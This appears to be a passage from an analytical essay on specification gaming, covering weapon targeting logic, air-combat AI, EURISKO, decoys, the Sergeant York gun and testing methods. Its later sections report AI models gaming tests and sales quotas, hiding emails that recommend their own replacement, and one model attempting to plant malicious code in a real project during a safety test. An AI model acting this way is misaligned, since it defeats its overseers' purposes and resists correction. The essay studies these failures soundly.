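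Each interceptor can go to any of three tracks, which makes nine allocations. They fall into four types:

| Allocation | Score: expected tracks destroyed | Expected damage prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One interceptor for each drone | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| One for the missile, one for a drone | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| Both for the same drone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both for the missile | 0.51 | 5.1 |

The program fires at the two drones and lets the missile through. The allocation that protects people best has the lowest score of all.

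Unlike the mine, this program searches for a way to achieve a result its programmers specified. It found one that does well on their measure but defeats the measure's purpose. The program has no learned components. Its code is as fixed as the mine's trigger, and it would do the same thing every time it met the same three tracks. So a fixed-logic weapon can game its specification if its logic includes a search.

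A competent programmer would have foreseen this case and weighted the tracks by the damage they could do. But the number of allocations grows very quickly with the number of interceptors and tracks. Ten of each give ten billion allocations, too many for anyone to read through to find the ones that score too high by mistake. And if the weights come from a threat ranker, the program will tend to assign interceptors to the tracks whose threat the ranker has overstated.

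The same program is a mixed case on adaptation. Suppose the drones start carrying jammers that halve an interceptor's chance of hitting them. The program will allocate its interceptors differently only if somebody updates its table of hit probabilities. If the analyst counts that table as part of the program's policy, the update changes the policy. Otherwise, it just gives the same policy a new input.

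### ALPHA

ALPHA is a program that flies groups of simulated combat aircraft. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe it as a tree of fuzzy rules, which use loose categories such as "far away" instead of exact thresholds. A typical rule fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the mission's shots have been very accurate. In the mission they analyse, ALPHA used more than 150 inputs and flew four aircraft against two that had longer-range missiles.

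People can read ALPHA's rules, and a retired Air Force colonel, Gene Lee, helped develop its tactics. But the developers also tuned the rules with their own learning system, EVE, which searched much like a genetic algorithm. EVE generated a population of ALPHAs, ran each through simulated missions, scored them, produced a new population and repeated the process. The ALPHAs first fought an existing Air Force controller and later fought fixed versions of ALPHA. When Lee flew against a mature version, he could not score a kill, and it shot him down every time.

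Ernest and Cohen knew that a crude score could mislead the search. A score that added points for kills and deducted them for misses and losses could rate two controllers equally even if one was never in danger and the other's enemies nearly fired. They therefore deducted points continuously for the danger each aircraft was in. They write that they designed the scoring to capture the meaning of good behaviour completely, which most scores fail to do. They report no case of ALPHA exploiting the score, but their paper presents early results rather than a search for exploits.

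ALPHA adapts slightly in flight, changing the range at which it fires if the enemy keeps evading its missiles. The developers wrote that adjustment in advance, so this too could be a fixed policy with an extra input. ALPHA can also revise its plans or create new ones every 6.5 milliseconds, but it is unclear whether it does this by scoring alternatives against each other. Its designer, Nick Ernest, played down any idea that it has a mind, calling it "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem" in WVXU's *UC grad beats Air Force simulated sparring match*.

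### Networks trained to dogfight

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winner, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final. *AI Versus Ace* reports that Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning over 4 billion simulated dogfights.

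*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the runner-up, which came from Lockheed Martin. The team trained three networks with different rewards and froze them, then trained a fourth to choose, ten times a second, which of the three should fly the aircraft. They built 13 versions of the whole agent and entered the one with the best record against three test opponents. The search at design time was therefore partly automatic and partly done by people comparing results.

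The finished agent is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it keeps manoeuvring into a firing position as its opponent dodges. It isn't an agent by itself in the sense of *Discovering Agents*, because its weights no longer change. It is hard to say whether it searches internally. The fourth network's last step is to pick the largest of three numbers, as a threat ranker would, but those numbers are not explicit estimates of a score.

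The contest's scoring left openings for a search to exploit. There was no gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − *d*) / 2500,

so an opponent took 0.2 units a second at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000. This spared the teams from having to train an agent when to pull the trigger, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and each agent received its opponent's exact position and speed without any sensor noise.

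The best-documented oddity is the head-on attack. Two of Pope and colleagues' three networks had a reward that did not depend on the direction of approach, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponents and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, real pilots must stay 500 feet apart and may not take head-on shots. The simulation left those rules out, and Aviation Week reports that both aircraft, including the one with a human pilot, routinely broke them.

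Whether this was gaming depends on what the organisers wanted. If they wanted a dogfight as pilots practise it, the agents exploited a missing constraint. If they wanted to know who would win in war, peacetime safety rules were irrelevant, though a pilot in a simulator still risks nothing by passing at 100 feet. The human did it too, which suggests that the missing rule mattered more than anything peculiar to a trained network.

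An agent could also win without aiming at anything, by luring its opponent below the 1,000-foot floor. In tests of the version that Pope and colleagues entered, only 8 of its 191 wins came from opponents breaking the floor.

DARPA's programme manager suspected that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). Pope and colleagues report no exploit of a simulator bug, but they did find that the network was brittle. Its outputs differed by about a millionth on different types of graphics processor, and at 50 actions per second the differences grew until they sometimes turned wins into losses. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

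Tests on real aircraft would expose any advantage that existed only in the simulator. DARPA's wider programme has since moved on to real aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL reported that the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an AI-piloted F-16 in May 2024, but that flight did not test the 2020 agents.

Clearer exploits are easy to find outside air combat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, most told first-hand by the researchers involved. In one, agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II left the area they controlled, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them.

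A well-known story from 2023 is a good illustration of specification gaming, but it is not evidence that any weapon has done it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator vetoed a strike, the drone killed the operator. After training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

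Freezing a network's weights does not remove an exploit learned in training. If OpenAI had stopped training the CoastRunners agent, the agent would have kept circling the lagoon. A weapon with frozen weights could likewise repeat an exploit from its training without searching in the field.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose new ideas and test them. Lenat wrote the original heuristics, and EURISKO could modify them and generate others. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of the war game *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players designed fleets of spaceships under a long rulebook and a fixed budget. EURISKO ran simulated battles between candidate fleets overnight, and Lenat discarded its poorer ideas in the mornings. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, won the tournament. The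 organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a different fleet that EURISKO had found.

EURISKO gets a "yes" in the last column of the table because of that second victory. After Lenat told it that the same ships would now have different effects, it produced another design. Lenat credited about 60 percent of the first win to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO.

The fleets count as gaming only from the organisers' point of view, because Lenat wanted to win and did. The organisers presumably wanted recognisable fleets, and they saw him follow their rules exactly and spoil the contest.

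Something closer to the CoastRunners boat's behavior happened inside the program. EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth, partly on whether it had helped discover valuable ideas. The score of one heuristic that the program had generated soon rose almost to the maximum. Lenat eventually worked out that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. The program could have modified any safeguard he wrote, so he had to prevent it from changing part of the code. EURISKO's search found this loophole in its scoring without a neural network or training data.

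### Hand-coded is not the same as free of search

The next table sorts these systems by where their logic came from and where a search took place. "No search" means no search beyond the ordinary thinking that goes into any design.

| | No search | Search at design time | Search at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hand-coded** | Pressure mine; homing torpedo | Sound trigger with a threshold picked from hundreds | Threat ranker; assignment program; EURISKO |
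| **Learned** | None, since training is itself a search | Frozen air-combat network; ALPHA's tuned rules | AlphaGo, whose networks guide a search over moves |

Some systems fit more than one cell. ALPHA belongs partly in the top row because people supplied some of its tactics. The frozen network would move to the right if its training had produced a mesa-optimizer. EURISKO searched during its own run time, which was design time for the fleets it produced.

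The assignment program has no learned components but can still produce an allocation that its programmers would reject. The frozen network, which is entirely learned, may only react in combat. Knowing that people wrote a weapon's rules by hand, or that the rules never change, is therefore not enough to rule out specification gaming. One also has to know whether a search took place, when it happened and which options it covered.

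## When the enemy or the test programme does the searching

People can also search for inputs that satisfy a weapon's rule. An acoustic torpedo that steers towards the louder side does not compare options, but an enemy navy can try different noises until it finds one that draws the torpedo away. The torpedo's developers can search too, by repeatedly modifying it until it passes its trials.

### Two meanings of adversarial Goodhart

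In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Three can occur with a single optimizer. In one of these, the proxy and the goal are only loosely correlated, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone (an example from Demski and Garrabrant). The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, involves a second party. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) summarise it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy.

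In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) gives the example of an electricity market where a program sets prices by known criteria. A company that owns power plants can time its maintenance so that the program sets prices that suit the company, as Enron legally did. The program works correctly, and the company profits because it can predict what the program will do.

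*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" differently, to mean that an AI system's policy actively manipulates its own proxy. The models in that study were not powerful enough to do this.

A weapon games its own rule if it searches for a way to score well that defeats the rule's purpose, as the assignment program did when it fired at two drones and let the missile through. Somebody else can also game the rule by searching for inputs that make the weapon respond as they want. A mine doesn't search, so it can't game its own rule, but an enemy can look for a way to cross the minefield that exploits the trigger.

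In Manheim's simplest model of an opponent, the opponent may need to change very little. The victim wants a high value of some quantity *x* but sees only a noisy reading of it, so it picks the option with the highest reading. The opponent wants the victim to end up with a low *x* and can select cases where the noise is large.

The threat ranker, which recommends the radar track with the highest score, fits this model. Suppose the most dangerous track reliably scores 70, and a nearly harmless one has a true threat of 50. If the error in the second track's score has a standard deviation of 5, that track outranks the dangerous one about once in 30,000 tries. If the opponent can raise the standard deviation to 20, this happens about one time in six. If the opponent then sends ten such tracks with independent errors, the chance that at least one outranks the real threat is 82 percent. The errors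 still average zero, so a check for bias would not detect the problem.

Manheim expects simple agents to be the easiest to manipulate if the opponent has an accurate model of them. He adds that older and slower systems become more vulnerable as people discover new methods. Both points apply to fixed-logic weapons, because an opponent who works out the weapon's rule can rely on it until somebody changes it.

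### Noise-makers and chaff

In September 1943, German submarines began to use the T5, a torpedo that homed on the propeller noise of convoy escorts. Allied navies had expected a weapon of this kind, and within weeks their ships were towing noise-makers. The British version, called Foxer, was a set of metal pipes that banged together in the water behind the ship. A torpedo that steered towards the loudest source could head for the pipes instead of the propellers. The noise also interfered with the escort's own sonar.

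The torpedo's rule responds to a noise-maker much as it would to a passing ferry, since both are loud and neither is an escort. But the ferry's noise is a side effect of its propellers, whereas the Allies made the noise-maker's pipes loud to match the rule.

Manheim defines input spoofing as giving false evidence to a victim that learns from its data, and input filtering as hiding true evidence from such a victim. A torpedo with fixed logic doesn't learn, so a false signal doesn't change its rule, but the signal only has to deceive the torpedo once, during the attack.

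The loss of the cargo ship *Atlantic Conveyor* in the Falklands War is harder to classify. On 25 May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets, anti-ship missiles that find their target by radar in the final part of flight. The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. According to *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on a website about the frigate, the chaff "may have diverted the missile away from us" and towards the cargo ship.

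*Atlantic Conveyor*, a more detailed online account, infers that the missiles discarded the false target as they passed behind Ambuscade and then scanned for another. Two large ships lay ahead. The aircraft carrier Hermes was bow-on to the missiles and emerging from her own chaff. The other, Atlantic Conveyor, was turning onto an ordered course and was almost side-on, so she would have given the larger echo. The missiles set her on fire, twelve men died, and she later sank.

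If this unofficial reconstruction is right, the British gamed the missiles' rule only for the few seconds while the seekers followed the chaff. The missiles then selected *Atlantic Conveyor* by applying their ordinary rule to a real ship, whose turn happened to make her echo larger. Without the decoy, though, they might never have scanned again from that position. A decoy can therefore fool a missile and still move the danger to another ship.

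Argentina had hoped to hit a carrier, but the missiles destroyed a British ship carrying helicopters that the landing force needed. For Argentina, the attack was at most a partial failure.

Ambuscade's crew also did little searching of their own that day. They used chaff, and other people had worked out years earlier what it should look like to a radar. An opponent's search, like a weapon's, can take place at design time or during the battle.

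"Gaming" is a slightly awkward word for what the British did. The student who copies homework has accepted a task and defeats its purpose. A ship's captain never accepted the missile's objective as a task, and deceiving enemy weapons is an ordinary part of war. A weapon's developers are closer to the student, because a government has given them an objective and pays them for meeting it.

### The Sergeant York gun

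Organisations can game a target without any software. Thomas and Uminsky report that after England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, staff saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69 percent of patients said they had been seen within that time.

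A weapons programme's contract specifications are a similar proxy. In 1977, the US Army began a programme for a gun to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. The result was the M247 Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, with two 40 mm cannons aimed by radar and computer. The Army planned to buy 614 from Ford Aerospace, but Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64.

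GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes two sets of tests from the programme's last year. In one, testers measured the gun against its contract under controlled conditions, and it met 141 of 163 specifications. The other simulated combat, and the Pentagon's independent test office found the gun ineffective in it because it brought down too few helicopters and the forces it was protecting suffered heavy losses. Some of the helicopters stayed beyond its range.

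Ford's warranty required it to fix any failure to meet the specifications, but did not cover performance in the simulated combat. Congress also relied on the specifications, and would release further money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded them, Time reported in September 1985. When Weinberger cancelled the gun, Ford replied that it had met the Army's contractual requirements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). GAO, however, counted 22 requirements that it had missed.

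Much of this was plain misspecification. Major Michael Ditton concluded in a case study of the gun, published in an Army legal journal (Department of the Army, 1988), that the specifications did not describe a realistic battlefield. The gun's effective range was four kilometres, and by 1985 Soviet helicopters could attack from six. A contractor could have met every requirement honestly and still delivered a gun those helicopters could outrange. Ford also left out night vision to save money, but the Army had explicitly allowed its contractors to trade that requirement away.

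Other episodes look more like a search for a passing result:

- **The targets.** In a 1984 test, the gun's radar could not detect a stationary drone helicopter whose rotors were turned by electric motors. Testers added devices that strengthened its radar echo, and needed four before the gun found it, in an account the Department of the Army case study takes from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook. This would have been a fair correction if the drone's echo was weaker than a real helicopter's. If it was not, the testers had changed the target to suit the gun.
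- **The count.** Ford said that in live firing in June 1985 the gun destroyed nine of ten aircraft. Congressman Denny Smith replied that a video showed far more than 18 passes by the targets, which would put the success rate per pass below half. The Pentagon's chief tester, John Krings, also noted that the targets could neither manoeuvre nor hover, according to Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985).
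- **The requirement.** The contract allowed eight seconds to react to a target. The gun took 10 to 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 against aeroplanes. Senior Army officials later disowned the requirement as unrepresentative of modern battle. They may have been right, but they were also removing a test that the gun had failed.

In the simulated combat, the Army was to judge the gun effective if friendly forces lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than they did with the older Vulcan gun. One group of Army evaluators thought that the 51 valid half-hour trials might be too few and that conditions varied too much between them. They gave more weight to the 1,200 or so individual opportunities to engage an aircraft, and found the gun ineffective.

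A second Army agency excluded the trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. On this smaller sample the gun met the criteria, although the agency acknowledged that they had limitations. A third evaluation, which became the Army's official position, called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limitations.

Dropping the trials was defensible, since a trial without a threat provides little evidence about protection. The Defense Department told GAO that the first group's report was never meant to be final and that the last assessment used better data. But a search can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. If several analyses are defensible and the people choosing among them want the gun, they are more likely to make a favourable one official. The problem extended beyond this gun. GAO (1985) found that reports to Congress on major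 weapons sometimes omitted or misrepresented test results.

### The latrine fan

The best-known story about the Sergeant York is that its radar locked on to a fan in a latrine, but the evidence for it is weak. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, attributes the story to news reports and warns that not all the published stories about the gun are necessarily true. The radar did detect movement, so spinning blades could plausibly have looked like a helicopter's rotor.

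The Department of the Army case study cites only Easterbrook for the story. It dates the incident to November 1982, after the first guns came off the production line, but GAO's schedule has the first production gun arriving in March 1984. The gun may have been a prototype, or the date may be wrong. Easterbrook also wrote that Ford officials asked the reporter who broke the story to call the object a "building fan" or "exhaust fan", which suggests that something did happen.

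Some reporters also concluded, apparently wrongly, that the Army had faked hits by blowing up target drones from the ground. According to an eyewitness in the case study, the range safety officer ordered the drones destroyed only after the gun had hit them and knocked them out of control.

Even if the fan story is true, it is not an example of gaming, because nobody installed the fan to fool a radar, and nobody gained when the gun pointed at it.

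### Tuning a weapon until it passes

GAO and the case study describe repeated repairs to the Sergeant York, but not engineers adjusting a detection threshold until the gun passed. The Army used a "test-fix-test" approach, in which developers test a weapon, correct what went wrong and test it again. This can be a slow search against a proxy, in which people produce candidate designs and score them by trial.

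A weapon can pass a test by luck alone if the team tries enough versions. Suppose a gun must hit 16 of 20 drones, and none of the team's fixes makes any difference, so every version has a true hit rate of 60 percent. A single version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the team tries ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 41 percent, and that version will still hit only 60 percent of its targets in battle.

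Tuning can also make the weapon worse in a way the trial doesn't measure. The next table shows a hypothetical gun with three possible thresholds for how closely an object must resemble an enemy aircraft.

| Threshold | Enemy drones detected, out of 20 | Result (pass mark 16) | Friendly aircraft misidentified per 1,000 flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 13 | Fail | 1 |
| Medium | 16 | Pass | 5 |
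| Loose | 19 | Pass | 30 |

If the engineers start with the strict threshold and loosen it until the gun passes, they will stop at medium. The gun now detects more enemies but misidentifies five times as many friendly aircraft. If no friendly aircraft fly in the trials, the engineers can't notice this. Whether the change makes the gun worse overall depends on how many friendly aircraft it will meet, but the change helps the gun pass the trial either way.

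This is specification gaming at design time, even if the engineers never intended it, provided the change defeats what the commander wanted.

Repeated testing is also how engineers make real improvements, and a pass is stronger evidence when each fix addresses a known fault. The Army developed its Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar accelerated strategy and fielded it in just over six years. GAO points out that this weapon was simpler and did not have to find or follow moving targets. Its schedule also included a final operational test before full production, which the Sergeant York's original plan lacked.

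### Is every misspecified rule latent gaming?

These cases suggest an argument that misspecification and gaming are the same failure. Somebody could exploit any misspecified targeting rule by finding an object that wrongly matches the target profile and putting it in front of the weapon. Every misspecified rule would then be a latent case of gaming, and an accident would differ from a decoy only in that nobody had yet searched for such an object.

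The argument is right that one gap can produce both:

| Rule | Accident | Somebody games the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explode under a heavy load | A tractor drives over the mine | A tank pushes a heavy roller ahead of it to set off mines |
| Steer towards the louder side | The torpedo follows a ferry | A warship tows a noise-maker |
| Set a price by formula from a rival's price | Two sellers' programs push up each other's prices | Someone posts prices that trigger a discount |
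| Treat a silent, diving object as a missile | The Patriot battery fires on the Tornado | None in the 2003 inquiries |

The pricing example comes from Manheim. Two simple programs on Amazon, each following a fixed formula, drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Neither program was searching for that result. Commenters on a blog post about the incident suggested that people could exploit such formulas to get discounts.

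A gap in the specification can be gamed only if someone benefits from it, finds it and can supply the input that exploits it. A farmer gains nothing from setting off a mine. Iraq would have welcomed the loss of the Tornado, but it had not disabled the jet's transponder or chosen its flight path.

A rule can be gameable before anyone games it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A defender of the argument could reply that "latent" means only this, which is a fair description of the rule and a good reason to worry about the gap. But the possibility of gaming does not show that gaming caused a particular accident. The Patriot's criteria could have been open to an enemy's deception even though no deception brought down the Tornado.

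The difference also affects how often a weapon fails. Suppose a battery's rule misclassifies one object in 100,000, and 10,000 objects pass during a war. If those objects arrive by chance, the expected number of errors is 0.1. But an enemy who learns which kind of object the battery misclassifies could send ten of them in one night.

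## Detecting and testing for each failure

An accident, an enemy's decoy and a loophole in a weapon's own scoring can all leave the same wreckage, so investigators have to work out why the weapon fired. This is easiest if the weapon followed a fixed rule and stored its sensor readings, because anyone with a copy of the rule can then check which conditions the readings met. For the Tornado in Kuwait, the conditions met were a descent towards the battery and a silent transponder.

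Some weapons keep no such record. A mine destroys itself, so investigators have to infer its trigger from fragments or from other mines in the same field. Even the Patriot incidents often left too little data to settle the cause.

A system that games its score looks successful, because people usually monitor it with the same measure it games. The CoastRunners agent outscored human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought its training had gone well. The problem showed up only on measures that training had not optimized, such as whether the boat finished the race.

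Plain misspecification can also produce a false success. By its own criteria, the Patriot battery had shot down an anti-radiation missile, though the target was not one. But no search had selected that error for its high score, so comparing a random sample of the battery's engagements with the wreckage would give a fair estimate of how often it goes wrong. When a search has selected behaviour for its score, the highest-scoring results deserve the most suspicion, as with the threat ranker, whose top track had the largest error of the ten.

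### Four diagnostic checks

The easiest check is to rerun the software on the recorded data and compare its output with the written rule. If the two differ, the cause is an implementation bug. If they agree and the target was still wrong, the fault is in the sensor data or the rule.

A replay has to reproduce the computer's internal state as well as its sensor data. At Dhahran, a Patriot computer that had just rebooted would have tracked the same Scud correctly, because the error came from 100 hours of clock drift.

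Replaying a learned agent may give a rate instead of a single answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack again in 83 percent of the replays, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent of replays. A repeatable result does not rule out gaming, however, because the weapon-to-target assignment program would fire at the same two drones on every replay.

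A second check is to change the score and run the search again. If the CoastRunners targets in the lagoon stopped giving points, a newly trained agent should stop circling there. If the assignment program's designers counted the missile as ten drones, the program would send both interceptors at the missile. This check can't be used on a mine, which has no score. *Discovering Agents* describes a closely related test for agents, which varies the effects of a system's actions instead of its score.

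Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a version of this check on AI models that sort a user's email. In one condition, a colleague recommended replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. In the other, the colleague recommended replacing the email assistant, which was the model itself. The researchers measured gaming as how much more often a model hid the second message than the first, so a model that hid both equally often scored zero.

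Engineers can also strengthen the search by giving it more time or more candidates. If the system is gaming, its score should rise while an independent measure of the purpose gets worse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed their tasks more often when allowed more reasoning. The effect was weak, with overlapping error bars in three of the six cases, and it reversed in some settings. A very weak search can also show no gaming because it isn't capable enough to game the task. Before reinforcement learning, some models rarely cheated at the more complicated tasks because they could not get far enough to do so.

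The remaining check is to patch the gap and see whether the system finds a new one. If a mine's makers raise its threshold to 300 kg, a car that puts 250 kg on the plate passes safely, and the mine has no other way to destroy it. The hypothetical weapon, however, scores better when its microphones record fewer gunshots, so if its designers stop it from disabling the microphones, it might learn to drown out the shots with constant noise. A new loophole after a patch is strong evidence of a search, while finding none is weaker evidence against one, since the search may need more time.

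| Check | Misspecified fixed rule | System that games its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay the input | Same output, as the rule requires | Same output, or the same output at some rate |
| Change the score and search again | No effect | Behaviour moves to whatever now scores well |
| Strengthen the search | There is no search to strengthen | Score rises, purpose suffers |
| Patch the gap | The gap stays closed | Another loophole may appear |

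The last three checks require access to the search. Investigators with only a frozen network can replay its inputs, but they must retrain it to see what a different score would have produced.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system conforms to its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. A mine specified to explode under every load above 150 kg, and under no other, passes verification if it does exactly that. Validation checks whether the 150 kg threshold is a sensible way to recognise a tank.

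In a requirements review, people read each rule before anyone builds it and ask what else would satisfy it. A farmer could point out that a tractor is heavy enough to set off the mine. A pilot could tell Patriot's programmers that friendly jets sometimes dive towards their own airfields, and that transponders break. A review is cheap and checks directly for misspecification, but it finds only the problems that the reviewers think of.

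Boundary-value tests use inputs at and just beside each threshold. Suppose an electronic fuze should fire above 150 kg, but the programmer wrote "at least 150". Loads of 100 and 250 kg give the right result, and only a load of exactly 150 kg exposes the mistake. Running time needs boundary tests too. The clock error at Dhahran was harmless after one hour of operation but serious after 20, so no short test could have revealed it.

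Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a battery fires only if an object has a missile's echo, a missile's speed and a heading towards the battery, and gives no friendly reply. Two tests are enough to run both branches, one in which the battery fires and one in which it doesn't. Aviation software often has to meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes five tests here: one that meets all four conditions and four that each break one of them. Testing every combination would take 16. With 20 conditions, the stricter standard takes 21 tests, while every combination takes more than a million. Even full coverage cannot reveal that a condition is missing from the program, because it measures only the code that was written.

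Model checking is more thorough. A program works through every state that a simplified model of the system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated property. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer ordered launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode. A toy model would record whether the mode is automatic, whether a launcher is ready, whether there is a missile track and whether an operator has consented to fire. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 states. If engineers asked whether the battery could ever fire without consent, the checker would return the fatal sequence, in which a track appears in automatic mode and somebody readies a launcher. Real systems are much larger, and 30 such facts give about a billion states.

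Hazard analysis starts from a loss, such as a friendly aircraft shot down, and works backwards to its possible causes. In one common method, analysts take each command and ask what happens if it is given when it should not be, is not given when it should be, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts too long or not long enough. In the Kuwait case, they would trace the mistaken launch command to the computer labelling a jet as a missile, and trace that error to a dead transponder and a crew cut off from the wider air picture. Each cause suggests a test. For example, testers could fly a friendly jet with its transponder off down towards a battery whose launchers are disarmed.

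### A proof takes its specification for granted

Let *P* be the program, *S* the specification and *x* any input. Formal verification proves that

*P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every *x*.

A proof gives a stronger guarantee than tests can, since it covers inputs that nobody tried. But it checks the program against the specification, not against the designer's intent. Wherever the two differ, the proof guarantees that the program will do the wrong thing. If the specification calls for an explosion above 150 kg, a mine proved to meet it will explode under a tractor wheel that puts 250 kg on it, and that explosion is consistent with the proof.

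The same applies to an optimizer. If engineers proved that the assignment program always returns the highest-scoring allocation, the proof would guarantee that the program fires at the two drones and lets the missile through.

Designers using formal methods can detect some misspecification by writing down more of their intent and proving that the system satisfies it. In the toy model of the F/A-18 shootdown, a battery in automatic mode fires exactly as its designers specified. The conflict is detectable because somebody separately wrote that the battery should never fire without consent.

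For the mine, the added requirement might be that it never explodes under a civilian vehicle. If a tank and a tractor can both put 250 kg on the plate, any rule based only on load must treat them alike. Engineers can therefore prove, before anyone lays the mine, that no threshold will meet the requirement and still stop that tank. But people also wrote the added requirement, and no proof can show that they chose the right one.

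### What 3,000 clean trials show

Validation usually ends with trials. If a weapon's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The limit is close to 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials it is about 1 in 1,000, because

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

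A single failure among the 3,000 trials would loosen the limit to about 1 in 630. Even at the tighter limit of 1 in 1,000 per sortie, the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 would have meant 41 wrongful engagements. Testers would need 60,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 20,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate when testing a fixed rule. If testers fly the same drone along the same path 3,000 times, the rule receives nearly the same input each time, so the testers learn about little more than one case.

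The trials must also be representative of actual use. Suppose one friendly flight in 5,000 involves a steep descent with a silent transponder, and the rule fails every time this happens. If testers draw 3,000 flights at random from all friendly traffic, they still have a 55 percent chance of missing the problem. If they identify that situation through a hazard analysis, they can find the fault in one trial, because the rule responds to it the same way every time. Random trials are better for estimating how often a fixed rule will fail, and deliberately chosen trials are better for finding the situations in which it fails.

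### What sampling misses and a search finds

Sampling ordinary conditions is much less reassuring for a system that searches. Suppose that one candidate behaviour in a million is a loophole that scores higher than any honest behaviour. If a search samples *N* candidates at random, its chance of finding at least one loophole is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

| Candidates sampled | Chance of finding a loophole |
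| --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Testers who look at 3,000 random candidates will almost certainly see no loophole. They can correctly conclude that fewer than one candidate in 1,000 is a loophole. But the search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it will choose a loophole if it comes across one. The testers needed to know how likely the search was to reach a loophole, which a random sample doesn't measure.

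The assignment program can allocate ten interceptors to ten tracks in ten billion ways. If one in a million of these allocations is a loophole, there are 10,000 loopholes, but a reviewer who reads 3,000 allocations at random will probably see none.

Real searches rarely draw candidates at random. Training usually moves from one good candidate to a slightly better one, so it can reach a loophole much sooner than the table suggests, or get stuck on a solution that works as intended.

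Testing the finished system helps if the search is over. Once training has settled on circling the lagoon, one race is enough to reveal it, provided somebody watches the boat as well as the score. A run-time search is harder to test because it starts again in every new situation. Suppose a weapon's planner examines 100,000 options per decision in trials and five million after a computer upgrade. In the same situation, its chance of finding a loophole rises from under 10 percent to over 99 percent, although the code and the surroundings are unchanged. A faster computer doesn't make a fixed rule any better at finding loopholes, but an enemy can still search for inputs that fool the rule, and the same arithmetic applies if the enemy tries a million variations on a decoy.

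### Cheating rates in language models

The best recent measurements of gaming come from tests of language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published one set in May 2026, using eight settings in which a model can game its task. Three of the settings involve coding. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by logging invalid sales.

In two of the coding settings, the researchers altered one test in each programming problem so that it expected a wrong answer. The model has three attempts, with feedback after each on which tests it failed. A correct program must fail the altered test, so a perfect score, which would normally conceal gaming, shows that the model gamed the tests.

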